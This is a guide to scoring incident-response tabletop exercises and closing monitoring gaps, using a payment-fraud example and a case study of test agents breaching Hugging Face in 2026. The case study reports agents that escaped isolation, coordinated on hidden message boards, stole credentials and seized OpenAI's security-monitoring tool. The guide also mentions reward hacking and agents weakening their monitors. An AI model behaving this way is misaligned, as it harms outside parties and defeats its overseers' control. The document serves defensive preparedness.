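The facilitator's questions can also reveal the failure. If she asks in turn one whether anyone checks the register, the players will start checking it. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) tells evaluators not to prompt players or answer questions for them. CoSN's *Facilitating a Tabletop Incident Response Exercise*, written for school technology leaders, adds that the most valuable insights sometimes come when the facilitator stays silent. At the wholesaler, she waits until a player has committed to an answer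 and the notetaker has written it down. She saves questions about anything nobody has mentioned until the end.

The keeper and the notetaker then grade each answer. An answer is *asserted* if nobody can produce a record to support it. It is *documented* if something written before the exercise supports it, such as the plan, a rota or the bank's terms. It is *demonstrated* if a record, such as the times at which the clerk closed past alerts, shows that the step has happened. Only documented and demonstrated answers count towards a pass. Afterwards, the deputy says she could have reached the head of finance through the airline. She may be right, but the clock stays as it was because nobody at the company has ever done so.

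A team can reasonably count documents as evidence, but call a pass provisional if it depends on them and test those steps live first. SANS observes that mature documentation for crisis management doesn't mean an organisation is ready to carry it out. ASIS, an association of security professionals, sets out four stages of preparation, from talking about roles to a live drill, and expects measured results, such as notification times, only from the drill. A stricter team might refuse to count documents at all, but they at least give others something to check. If only demonstrated answers counted, no plan could pass while it included a step the company had never needed, such as a recall on a Saturday.

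### The score sheet and its four verdicts

NIST's 2006 *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* recommends setting the evaluation criteria before the exercise so that the notetaker knows what to record. The wholesaler's notetaker therefore starts with a sheet that lists the steps. For each decision, she also writes down what triggered it and how the players reached it, as CISA advises. The completed sheet looks like this (all entries are illustrative).

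| Step | Signal | Monitor | Delay | Person with authority | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the register | Five changed entries | None | No limit | Nobody | No answer to grade |
| Review of payments | Payment record | Reviewer, 2% sample | No limit | Reviewer | Asserted ("she'd spot a strange account") |
| Alert | Payments to an account abroad | Nightly check | 16 h 40 min | Not needed | Demonstrated by the check's log |
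| Reading | Alert in the queue | Clerk | 36 h | Clerk | Demonstrated by the times of past alerts |
| Decision | Clerk's report | Not needed | 22 h | Head of finance | Documented in the plan |
| Freeze | Call to the bank | Not needed | 21 h | Head of finance | Documented in the bank's terms |

The last four delays add up to 95 hours and 40 minutes, which exceeds the time budget of 72 hours. To pass, the plan would need a total below 72 hours and a documented or demonstrated answer for every step counted. The wholesaler has those answers, but its plan fails because the total is too long. If the clerk's 36 hours had been only an assertion, the team would know less, because the real delay could be shorter or longer.

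The sheet leads to one of four verdicts. The failure was *not visible* if it left no signal that a monitor could have recognised. It was *visible but not flagged* if it left such a signal but no monitor raised an alert. It was *flagged but not acted on* if an alert reached someone but nobody acted to contain the failure. It was *acted on too late* if containment came after the point of no return. The verdict depends on how far the response got, so the verdict for the wholesaler's plan is *acted on too late*.

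Individual steps can receive their own verdicts. The diversion was not visible to the reviewer because the payment record matched the register. The changed entries were visible but not flagged. After the clerk's report, nobody with authority contacted the bank for almost a day. If the delay had come from a two-week holiday instead of a flight, the overall verdict would have changed to "flagged but not acted on".

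The distinction affects what the company spends money on. The company needs a new record or an outside source to compare against if a failure is not visible, and a better monitor if the failure is visible but not flagged. The wholesaler already had an alert and lost 79 hours between it and the freeze, but a team that records only "failed" may well buy a better monitor.

### Findings with an owner, a date and a retest

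The facilitator holds a short debrief before the players leave, so the notetaker can ask them about anything she missed. CISA recommends a second meeting without the players, in which the facilitators and evaluators compare notes and resolve contradictions. They then trace each problem back to its root cause. At the wholesaler, the clerk reads alerts every second day because almost all of them are false and nothing in the queue shows which ones could be urgent, so telling her to be more diligent would not fix the cause.

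The results go into an *after-action report*. The wholesaler's has four findings (again, all illustrative).

| Finding | Verdict | Repair | Owner | Date | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk read a true alert 36 hours after it arrived | Acted on too late | Mark alerts on changed bank details; the duty clerk reads them within 4 hours, every day | Head of finance | 30 October | Check reading times for three weeks, including weekends |
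| Only the head of finance may recall payments | Flagged but not acted on | The duty clerk may freeze payments, and the bank acts on her call within an hour | Head of finance | 30 October | Make a timed test call to the bank on a Saturday |
| No monitor examines the register | Visible but not flagged | Decide whether to flag every changed account | Engineer | 27 November | Repeat the exercise with an account in the supplier's own country |
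| The reviewer relies on the register that the agent edits | Not visible | Give her a list of accounts that the agent can't edit | Deputy | 27 November | Put a changed account into her sample |

A template from Ready Rating, a US preparedness programme, compares each objective's expected and actual outcomes, and has columns for the corrective action, the person responsible and the start date. The retest column is at least as important because, as Hsu points out in FedScoop, closing a ticket shows that someone completed an action, but not that the defence improved.

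Each owner needs the authority to make the repair. The engineer can mark urgent alerts in the queue, but he can't give the clerk permission to freeze payments. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, teaches a procedure in which elected and appointed officials or their delegates confirm the findings and decide which ones need action, namely the weaknesses that would continue to seriously impede performance if nobody resolved them.

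A short list is also more likely to get done. The National AI Centre aims for no more than three priority issues and one to three actions that a business could realistically take within a few months. This is why two of the wholesaler's findings have a later date. If the head of finance decides to accept one of them without fixing it, the report should record that decision under his name. The Cabinet Office recommends tracking attempts at improvement even when they prove unworkable.

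### The same failure after two repairs

The team carries out the first two repairs and recalculates the longest times, in hours, against the budget of 72 (illustrative figures).

| Step | Original plan | Faster reading only | Faster freeze only | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Reading | 48 | 4 | 48 | 4 |
| Decision and freeze | 24 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 96 | 52 | 73 | 29 |

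With both repairs, containment takes at most 24 + 4 + 1 = 29 hours, which is 43 hours under the limit. A faster freeze alone would miss the limit by an hour. Faster reading alone would meet it, but only if someone can reach the head of finance within the 24 hours allowed for the decision and freeze. If he is on a plane for a day before that, the total rises to 76 hours and the plan fails again. Allowing the duty clerk to freeze payments herself removes the need to reach him.

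Reading the alerts within four hours also takes some preparation. Reading all 25 takes more than six hours, but only six concern changed bank details, and the clerk can read those in 90 minutes. Those six are the five true alerts and one about the honest supplier that has changed banks. Nobody is in the office at 02:00, so the engineer moves the nightly check to 06:00, two hours before the duty clerk starts work. The rota has to include weekends. Otherwise, a payment diverted at 09:20 on a Friday would trigger an alert on Saturday morning, and the clerk might not reach it until 09:30 on Monday, ten minutes after the limit.

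The team then replays Monday's events. The alerts arrive at 06:00 on Tuesday, and the clerk has read the marked ones by 09:30. The bank freezes the payments by 10:30, about 25 hours after the first one, and the company recovers all of Monday's money. The honest supplier also gets paid, because the clerk called it before she acted. The pass is provisional because the evidence for the new times is a rota and a letter from the bank. The company still has to confirm those times with live tests.

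In the second round, the adversary player has the fraudster use an account in the suppliers' own country. The nightly check flags nothing, so no one has an alert to read within four hours. The players learn of the diversion two weeks later, when a supplier asks where its money is. The verdict is "visible but not flagged," and the engineer can no longer wait until late November to decide about flagging every changed account.

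### How sessions go wrong

A bad session can still produce a convincing score sheet. The Oregon Office of Emergency Management's *Facilitator Handbook* attributes many failed exercises to poor facilitation, though it gives no figures, and warns that the most obvious choice of facilitator is not always the best. The notes from a session often show where it went wrong.

Senior staff may answer for the people who would be on duty. Dark Reading's *Top 6 Mistakes in Incident Response Tabletop Exercises* warns that an exercise quickly becomes a lecture if only one or two technical leaders speak. A sign of this in the notes is the same name beside most of the answers, including those about night shifts that person never works. NIST's guide recommends separate exercises for senior and operational staff at first, followed by a combined one. Separate exercises suit a large organisation, but at the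 wholesaler they would leave out the handover from the clerk to the head of finance, where the plan lost almost a day. There, the facilitator can put each question to the person who would be on duty and let the head of finance speak last.

In other sessions the players argue about the scenario, so its clock hardly moves and the notes fill up with remarks about whether a fraudster would really write such a letter. NIST's guide attributes this to long, detailed scenarios, which tempt people to dissect the story, and recommends short ones. The Oregon Office of Emergency Management suggests a ground rule that events occur as the facilitator presents them. The wholesaler makes an exception to this rule for objections that name a control. Other valid points go on a list for later, called a "parking lot" in the handbook.

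The facilitator may help the players too much, usually out of kindness, by handing over a card early or asking whether anyone has thought of looking at the register. The notetaker's record of triggers shows when this happened, and a decision that followed from a hint doesn't count. The scenario itself can also make success too easy. ISACA's *Five Key Considerations for Developing Crisis Management and Incident Response Tabletop Exercises* describes scenarios that always let the organisation succeed in the end as a common mistake. The Cabinet Office goes further and suggests that an exercise which shows a perfect plan was a wasted opportunity. That seems too strong for a retest, where the team hopes to pass, but an easy pass at the first attempt is a good reason to reread the triggers.

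Players also improve the plan during the exercise to avoid failing. When someone says, "We'd just block foreign accounts," the notes end up including a control that the company doesn't have. The Oregon handbook partly encourages this by telling players that recommended actions are worth more than the problems they identify. But it also limits players to existing assets, and a scored exercise depends on that limit. The facilitator records the idea for the debrief without stopping the clock.

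Competition can also distort the result. CoSN mentions exercises in which teams earn points for acting quickly and follow their scores on a leaderboard. This may keep people attentive in the third hour, but a clerk who earns points for speed has a reason to freeze every payment on her list, including the honest supplier's.

Findings without an owner are easy to overlook, because everyone leaves thinking the session went well. The report contains phrases such as "we should review the alerts" or "finance to look into this", and the next exercise produces the same findings. CISA lists "No one is really in charge of that here" as a common observation in exercises. At the wholesaler, the facilitator keeps the players in the room until every finding has a name beside it. If nobody volunteers, she writes down the head of finance, who can delegate the work.

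## Gaps that exercises tend to reveal

The wholesaler's plan failed because of a slow queue, an absent manager and a rule about who may phone the bank, none of which has much to do with AI. Other organisations describe similar weaknesses and some specific to AI agents. Most of these weaknesses fall into eight groups, according to where the response fails between signal and containment.

The evidence for these gaps comes only partly from exercises. CISA used lessons from its two 2024 AI exercises in a playbook published in January 2025, and tested a draft in the second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The playbook is guidance on sharing information, so the main gap it points to is that companies and agencies had not settled who tells whom what. NIST IR 8621, the report on NIST's May 2026 workshop, summarises presentations, panel discussions and breakout sessions,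 according to ExecutiveGov, so it records what participants thought could go wrong rather than the results of an exercise.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, analyses cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experts about detecting such cases. The source closest to direct observation is *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026), a set of slides describing what the team Saul manages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) sees when it helps customers during security incidents.

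None of these sources gives frequencies, so the table follows the order of the chain and says nothing about which gap is most common.

| Where the chain breaks | Gap | Question that exposes it | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to record | The log is missing, has expired or comes from the agent itself | Can you show us this entry in a system the agent can't edit? | Experience of real incidents |
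| Record to monitor | No monitor examines the activity | When did anyone last reject something here? | Expert discussion and interviews |
| Monitor to alert | Events look harmless until someone joins them | Who would see all three events? | Expert interviews |
| Alert to person | Nobody owns the alert | Whose phone rings on Sunday? | Exercises on ordinary computer incidents |
| Person to incident | Nobody has agreed on a threshold | How many of these would make an incident? | Policy analysis and expert opinion |
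| Incident to decision | Nobody present may stop the system | Who may stop it today, and where is that written? | Experience of real incidents |
| Decision to containment | The stop leaves credentials or copies active | The agent's process is dead. What can still act? | Experience of real incidents, expert discussion |
| Outside the organisation | A vendor or a stranger has to notice | What would you know if they never called? | Expert discussion |

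### Missing records and unwatched activity

Logs can't be collected after the event, and Saul reports that customers lack AI-specific records such as prompts and responses, model version history and traces of an agent's decisions. An exercise reveals this gap when the keeper of evidence looks for a real example of an entry and finds none. Saul proposes a reference card that lists, for each business function, the questions an investigator would ask, the log that contains the answers and the query that retrieves them. Analysts then practise retrieving the evidence in a simulation.

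Saul also advises checking that logs last at least as long as the mean time to detect an incident, starting with the most critical systems. However, detection times vary widely, so retention should cover the slow cases as well. In Farhang and Grossklags's data on older attacks, a company that kept its logs for exactly the mean time would have lost the earliest entries in about 28% of cases, the same cases where it would need them most.

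An exercise may also reveal that a log comes from the agent under investigation. A TechRadar contributor notes that agents have weakened their own monitors, and recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim. The usual fix is an independent record, such as the database's own log of logins.

Better logs need more storage and, more seriously, put privacy at risk. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. If a health insurer kept every conversation with its chatbot for two years, it would accumulate customers' diagnoses, and their theft could do more harm than the failure the logs were meant to explain. The insurer could keep the record of the chatbot's actions for two years but delete the full text after 30 days unless an alert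 came in during that time. But the text would then be gone if nobody discovered a failure until the third month.

Even good records help only if a monitor checks them for the agent's mistakes, and many security monitors look for other things. According to SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program*, standard rules for combining security logs react to volume, speed or known attack patterns, and miss an agent that goes beyond its task while everything else looks normal. For example, a shop's chatbot could promise refunds that the shop doesn't offer while the servers work normally and no intruder is present.

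In other cases, the person who is supposed to examine the activity has mostly stopped doing so. Bollinger and colleagues found that human oversight degrades as agents prove useful. Operators read outputs less critically, lose track of what the agent has done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. The monitoring plan still lists them as reviewers. Asking a reviewer when she last rejected something is a better test than asking whether she reviews, because almost everyone says yes to the second question. If she can't remember a rejection, the exercise can't show whether the agent is excellent or she is approving everything.

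Adding another monitor can close a gap, but it brings more false alarms. For some failures, operators can instead use a *canary*, a decoy such as a fake password file that no legitimate task requires. A canary rarely raises false alarms if staff know to leave it alone. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA suggests placing canaries in an agent's environment to detect agents with access beyond their intended bounds. Canaries don't help against an agent that does damage with the access it is supposed to have, such as the chatbot that promises refunds.

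### Events that look harmless until someone joins them

On the night it opened the customer database, the software company's repair agent read an old configuration file, logged in as an administrator and made an unusual network connection. Each action can be part of a legitimate repair, and each may appear in a different log that a different team reads.

Suppose the agent makes 200 repairs a night (all figures are illustrative). One repair in five involves reading a configuration file, one in twenty a new network connection and one in a hundred an administrator's login. If the three occur independently, a monitor that flags any of them raises

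200 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 50

alerts a night. A monitor that flags only repairs with all three raises 200 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.02, or one in 50 nights. The real number will be higher because the events are linked. Moving a database to a new server, for example, could easily involve all three. Even so, the joined alert would probably be rare enough for someone to read each one properly.

To test whether people would connect traces that reach them separately, the facilitator gives each of the three traces to the person who would really receive it and waits to see whether anyone compares notes. If the players see all three together, they will connect them in seconds, although nobody at the company would have had them all.

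The repair requires the logs to carry a common identifier for the agent and the task, which is tedious to arrange when several suppliers' products write them. SC Media recommends a registry that lists what each agent may do, because a detection system can't otherwise distinguish a legitimate new task from one that exceeds the agent's authority. Somebody has to update it with every change. Joining events also leaves less time to respond, because the monitor has to wait for the last one. If the third event is the harm itself, the company may have to flag the first two and accept more false alarms.

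### Alerts without an owner and oddities without a threshold

An alert can appear on a screen without anyone acting on it. This is one of the few gaps supported by actual exercises, since it is on CISA's list of common observations, although those exercises were not about AI. AI agents probably make the problem worse. For example, the security team may regard a strange refund as a customer service matter, while customer service may think the engineers are watching the chatbot.

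SC Media warns that a separate monitoring product for agents produces a second console that nobody watches, and advises sending records of agents' activity to the tools that security analysts already use. This seems right for a company that has such analysts, but it adds alerts to a queue that already overloads them. A small company may do better to send the few alerts that matter to the person who runs the business process. Either way, the plan needs to name a person for each shift and a backup in case that person doesn't answer, and the company has to pay for those hours.

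An owner who reads the alert still has to decide whether it is serious enough to act on. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation across the safety frameworks that AI companies have published. Their work is aimed at governments and leading developers, but ordinary businesses seem to have a smaller version of the problem. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says organisations have no shared definition of an AI incident.

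One definition would have to cover malfunctions as different as hallucinations (invented statements), failures in critical infrastructure, and chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves, all of which appear in NIST's opening slides for the workshop. A chatbot may produce a hundred hallucinations on a normal day, but a single conversation that encourages self-harm should alert someone immediately.

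The facilitator can ask each player to write down privately how many wrongly promised refunds would count as an incident. If the support manager writes 50, the lawyer writes one and the engineer writes that it depends on whether the error can be reproduced, the team has no agreed definition of an incident. The usual fix is a written severity scale, and the October guidance includes severity scoring among its preparations, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The scale should depend on facts the person on duty can see, such as the number of customers or the amount of money.

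People also use a threshold to decide what they may ignore. If three changed accounts count as an incident, a slow failure that changes two a day never counts as one. The scale therefore needs a clause that lets anyone on duty declare an incident below the threshold without justifying it at the time.

People may also avoid the word "incident" if it starts legal deadlines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns of a related problem between companies and governments in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It advises against information-sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger reporting duties, and against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. The Forum's members have an interest in lighter duties, but the incentive to avoid the word is real. A company can reduce it by using a different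 word, such as "hold", for the internal decision to pause and look, and leaving the legal classification to someone who isn't on call.

### Nobody present may stop the system

The wholesaler's deputy could approve payments but not recall them. Saul describes a more general form of the problem: customers improvise containment during an incident because nobody has worked out how each option would affect the business. Killing an agent can corrupt data that other systems depend on, and reverting to an earlier model can break connected services. Saul reports containment that did more damage than the attacker. People who suspect that containment might do harm will understandably want a manager's approval before they act.

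A simple calculation shows how sure they need to be. Let *C* be the cost of a pause, *L* the loss that a timely pause would prevent and *p* the probability that the failure is real. Pausing is worthwhile on average if

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose pausing a travel company's booking agent for an hour costs 2,000 euros in lost bookings and would prevent a loss of 100,000 euros (illustrative figures). The engineer on duty should pause the agent if she thinks the chance of a real failure is above 2%. Most people would wait until they were much surer, because colleagues will remember a needless pause and who ordered it. If the pause would also corrupt half-finished bookings and cost 40,000 euros to repair, the threshold rises to 42%, and waiting for more evidence may be sensible.

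The engineer can't estimate these costs at 02:25, so Saul recommends a decision tree for each component of an AI system. Each tree lists the ways to contain the component, what each would cost the business and who has the authority to accept that cost. Engineers, incident responders and the people who run the business process check it together. Understanding why a complicated system went wrong can take weeks, so Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment that covers what to do with the system in the meantime. An incident-response policy should also say when to keep watching a failure and when to intervene. Investigators and managers disagree about this because investigators want evidence and managers want the damage to end.

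Preparing the trees takes time from several busy people, and a tree is out of date as soon as someone connects the agent to a new tool. Letting junior staff pause the system also leads to more needless pauses. A company can limit the disruption by, for example, letting the person on duty pause the system for up to an hour and requiring a manager's approval for anything longer. This works only if someone has checked that a short pause is reversible.

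### A stop that leaves something running

When players say "We'd shut the agent down", the exercise often moves on, but the facilitator could usefully ask how. Security staff call an agent's accounts, keys and access tokens *non-human identities*, and Saul reports that those created by AI systems never appear in the inventories that incident responders use. When someone compromises one, the team can't tell what it gives access to, how to revoke it or which part of the business would stop working without it.

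Participants in the NIST workshop discussed *authorization-scoped containment*, which means revoking an agent's permissions wherever it runs. The repair begins with an inventory that names a human owner for each identity, and then needs a tested procedure for revoking that identity. TechRadar's contributor recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential, so that revoking it stops only that agent. A key shared by five programs is much harder to revoke, because revoking it stops all five.

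Short-lived credentials add a risk of their own, since every agent stops working if the service that renews them fails. They also don't end access immediately unless the company can revoke them early. If a token lasts an hour and the company only refuses to renew it, the agent may keep access for up to an hour, so the team has to add that hour to the time to contain.

Copies of an agent are harder to find than its access keys. According to National Law Review's summary, the October guidance covers *persistence mechanisms*, such as code that relaunches a program or reopens access later. It singles out copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running the model where nobody monitors it. Companies that rent a model over the internet don't hold its weights, so they should worry more about a scheduled job or a second agent that the first one started. Under the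 guidance, operators confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. This check prolongs the outage, so the team should include it when estimating the cost of a stop.

Containment may fail in an exercise because detection came too late. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. If an exercise ends with 40 credentials to revoke because the agent had a week to collect them, an alert on the first day would help more than a faster revocation tool.

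### Waiting for a vendor or a stranger to notice

Many companies rent their agents, and the vendor sees much of what the agent does. Bollinger and colleagues note that many of the most informative traces, such as data on the model's internal operation and the provider's logs of requests, are proprietary. They add that the cloud providers and other vendors that can see those traces aren't the ones now monitoring for AI safety risks. A company's monitoring plan may therefore assume, without saying so, that the vendor would alert it to a problem.

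The gap shows when the facilitator asks for the vendor's emergency number and for the contract clause that requires the vendor to call the customer's. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop called for contracts with audit rights, duties to notify customers of incidents, and commitments to provide evidence. They also noted that procurement channels can limit access to information during an incident. A company that bought its agent through a reseller, for instance, may have no contract with the firm that runs the model.

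Large customers may get such clauses, at a price, but a wholesaler will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It can still monitor the systems the agent acts on. TechRadar's contributor suggests learning what an agent's normal behaviour looks like in those systems, because the company keeps their audit logs even when the vendor hosts the agent. This avoids much of its dependence on the vendor but takes some engineering work, and the company still can't see why the agent did something.

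Sometimes someone outside the organization notices a failure first, as some real incidents in 2026 showed. That person needs a way to report it, and the October guidance includes inbound reporting channels. A contact address on a website is easy to set up, but someone has to read the messages every day and separate genuine warnings from advertising and unrelated complaints. A facilitator can test whether staff know where to send a warning by giving whoever answers general enquiries a polite but vague email from an unknown company and tracking where it goes. If the email takes three days to reach the right person, a plan that depends on outside warnings has to include those three days in its time to alert.

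### Why exercises find so many communication faults

A sceptic may suspect that exercises find faults in communication and authority because those are the faults conversation can reveal. Everyone at the table learns something about the real company when the deputy says she can't recall a payment, but if the engineer says his monitor would flag the payment, they learn only what he believes.

The published exercises support this suspicion. Three of the four main objectives of CISA's series mention information sharing, so its lessons were likely to be about that too. RAND's "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises simulate a meeting in which senior US national security officials consider a crisis and recommend a response. This can expose disagreement about what to do, but it doesn't test whether anyone would notice the crisis, because the meeting begins after someone has.

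Discussion may even misdiagnose communication faults. Lucas, who took part in a CISA exercise, suggests that the main problem may be a belief that the risks of sharing information outweigh the benefits, rather than a lack of channels for sharing it. A company's staff may likewise ask for a new chat channel when a clerk already knows whom to tell but fears looking foolish.

Communication could still be the larger problem. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank areas of work. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance, and incident-response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness. But these rankings also come from interviews and a workshop, and some of the co-authors work for companies that sell AI security services. By contrast, Saul's slides draw on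 real incidents, and two of the three weaknesses they list are largely technical: missing logs and unlisted credentials. His sample consists of AWS customers in trouble, so it doesn't show how common either weakness is elsewhere, but it suggests that technical gaps matter more than a list of exercise findings would imply.

The practical consequence is that a clean result means different things for different gaps. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its plan has a gap in authority, and the same chance that a monitor is blind to the feared failure. A tabletop exercise would reveal the first gap 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time (all figures are illustrative). If the exercise finds neither, the chance of a gap in authority falls to

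0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

but the chance of a blind monitor falls only to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

The team has good reason to feel better about who may stop the system, and very little reason to feel better about the monitor.

The hidden timeline and the keeper of evidence raise the second detection rate somewhat, because they reveal activity that no monitor examines and logs that are missing. They can't reveal whether a monitor that reads the right log would still miss the failure. The notetaker's list of claims to test live should therefore include every technical claim the result depended on, such as "the check flags foreign accounts", even if the plan passed.

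## How monitoring fared in real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI later published a timeline with most entries timed to the minute, so we can compare the response with the time budget, as the wholesaler's team did on paper.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it ran the test in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck began to look for answers elsewhere. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's report and gives times in UTC.

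| Date in 2026 | Signal | What people did | Before or after code first ran at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get unauthorised internet access | An internal team notices at around this time, but training continues | 46 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity on the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, and advise that the run need not stop | 2 weeks before |
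| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage of an internal software service, and responders find that someone has gained administrator rights over it | They take the service offline and rebuild it; evaluations resume on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Nobody responds | Over 3 days before |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | Nobody at OpenAI responds | |
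| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer | 5 days after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 | Almost 8 days after |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 9 days after |

We have only OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew and when. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The company's investigation process was outside their scope, and they did not check the company's report. But they do show that there was plenty of activity to see. Within a few hours of the first message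 on the main board, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

### Eight days against 13 hours

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of linked servers. OpenAI's decisive alert came almost eight days after the first command. Even if staff had stopped the agents within a minute of the alert, they would have been about a week too late to prevent that access.

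The alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. Agents were carrying out these attacks by 19 July, and the company describes them as separate from the events that led to the break-in. Its responders discovered the connection because they found the stolen credentials and asked Hugging Face about them. On the wholesaler's score sheet, the break-in would count as visible but not flagged, and the activity before it as flagged but not acted on.

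Hugging Face's forensic timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions. The last was at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face therefore contained the attack about 46 hours after the first command, much faster than OpenAI but still more than three times too slowly. It may have been lucky, since Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish.

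The 13 hours are also only one way to measure the time budget. Secret credentials had already leaked from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, eleven and a half hours before the first command. For a team that fears credential theft, the point of no return had passed before the 13 hours began. But a time budget starts at the first observable signal, which for OpenAI came in May, so the company had more than six weeks. A team that waited until another company's servers were running its agents' commands would have had only 13 hours.

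On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the runs. The alert arrived just after 12:00 UTC, which was just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and by 16:00 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. An automatic pause might have prevented most of this, but it would have required identifying what to pause, and staff linked the alert to ExploitGym only later.

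The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came at weekends. OpenAI doesn't comment on this, and three dates may be a coincidence. They are still a good reason to calculate the four response times for a Sunday morning.

### When a prepared team would have stopped

OpenAI's plan could have included a rule to stop the run if an agent in a closed environment reached the internet or another agent, and to resume only when someone could explain how. A team that followed this rule would have stopped in late May. OpenAI could have written it without hindsight, because isolation was the whole purpose of the environment.

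But the people who noticed the activity in May have some excuse. The restrictions differed between workloads, and some runs had limited access to the web, so an agent that was online was not necessarily breaking the rules. Agents also take forbidden shortcuts so often that a company that stopped for every instance would rarely finish a training run. Researchers call these shortcuts *reward hacking*, and OpenAI describes it as present in all current frontier models.

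The decision of 27 June is harder to defend. The responders had traced an alert to its source and knew that agents meant to be isolated were sharing a message board and using an internal service to move through the network. OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons, but they may have thought that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. Asking whether the internal network was part of the test would have settled the matter, since it wasn't. Even a small suspicion would have justified stopping, because a delay of a few days in one evaluation is minor compared with a break-in at another company.

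On 5 July responders did much of what a good plan requires. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, and the next day they told the developer about the flaw. But they treated the incident mainly as damage to a service. Two days later evaluations resumed, and agents were soon back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Its on-call staff had known about the board for eight days, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. Events like these can look harmless until someone connects them, which here meant combining what different staff knew as well as what the logs recorded.

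It therefore seems fairest to say that the team should have stopped on 27 June. That would have taken no unusual foresight and left two weeks to find out what the agents were doing. The restart on 7 July was the last good opportunity, because a team can reasonably demand an explanation before switching something back on.

OpenAI had one more chance to limit the damage after Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It could have asked whether its own agents were the intruder, since less than two weeks earlier it had found an administrator-level compromise after heavy activity by those agents. The answer would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but perhaps in time to prevent the events of 19 July.

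Waiting probably also made the failure worse. The model behind most of the attack was in training during the weeks when agents had the first message board and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment and communicating through improvised channels. If an AI system is still in training, it can learn from behaviour that staff leave unaddressed, so the next failure may come faster.

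### Whether early signals "could" or "should" have led to a response

Press accounts differ on how much OpenAI admitted because the company published two documents on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both quote the "could have" wording.

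"Should" is a stronger admission than "could" because it means the company fell short of its own expectations, not just that an earlier response was possible. The post goes further and lists, among the causes of the incident, weaknesses in how staff responded to and escalated early warnings. Neither sentence claims that an earlier response would have prevented the break-in, although The Next Web's headline suggests it.

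The Next Web also calls the alarm of 27 June a "second alert", implying that the May sighting was the first. OpenAI says only that an internal team observed the May event. A monitoring plan has to distinguish alerts from observations, because an observation that stays within one team has not reached anyone who is expected to act on it.

### OpenAI's explanation and the objections to it

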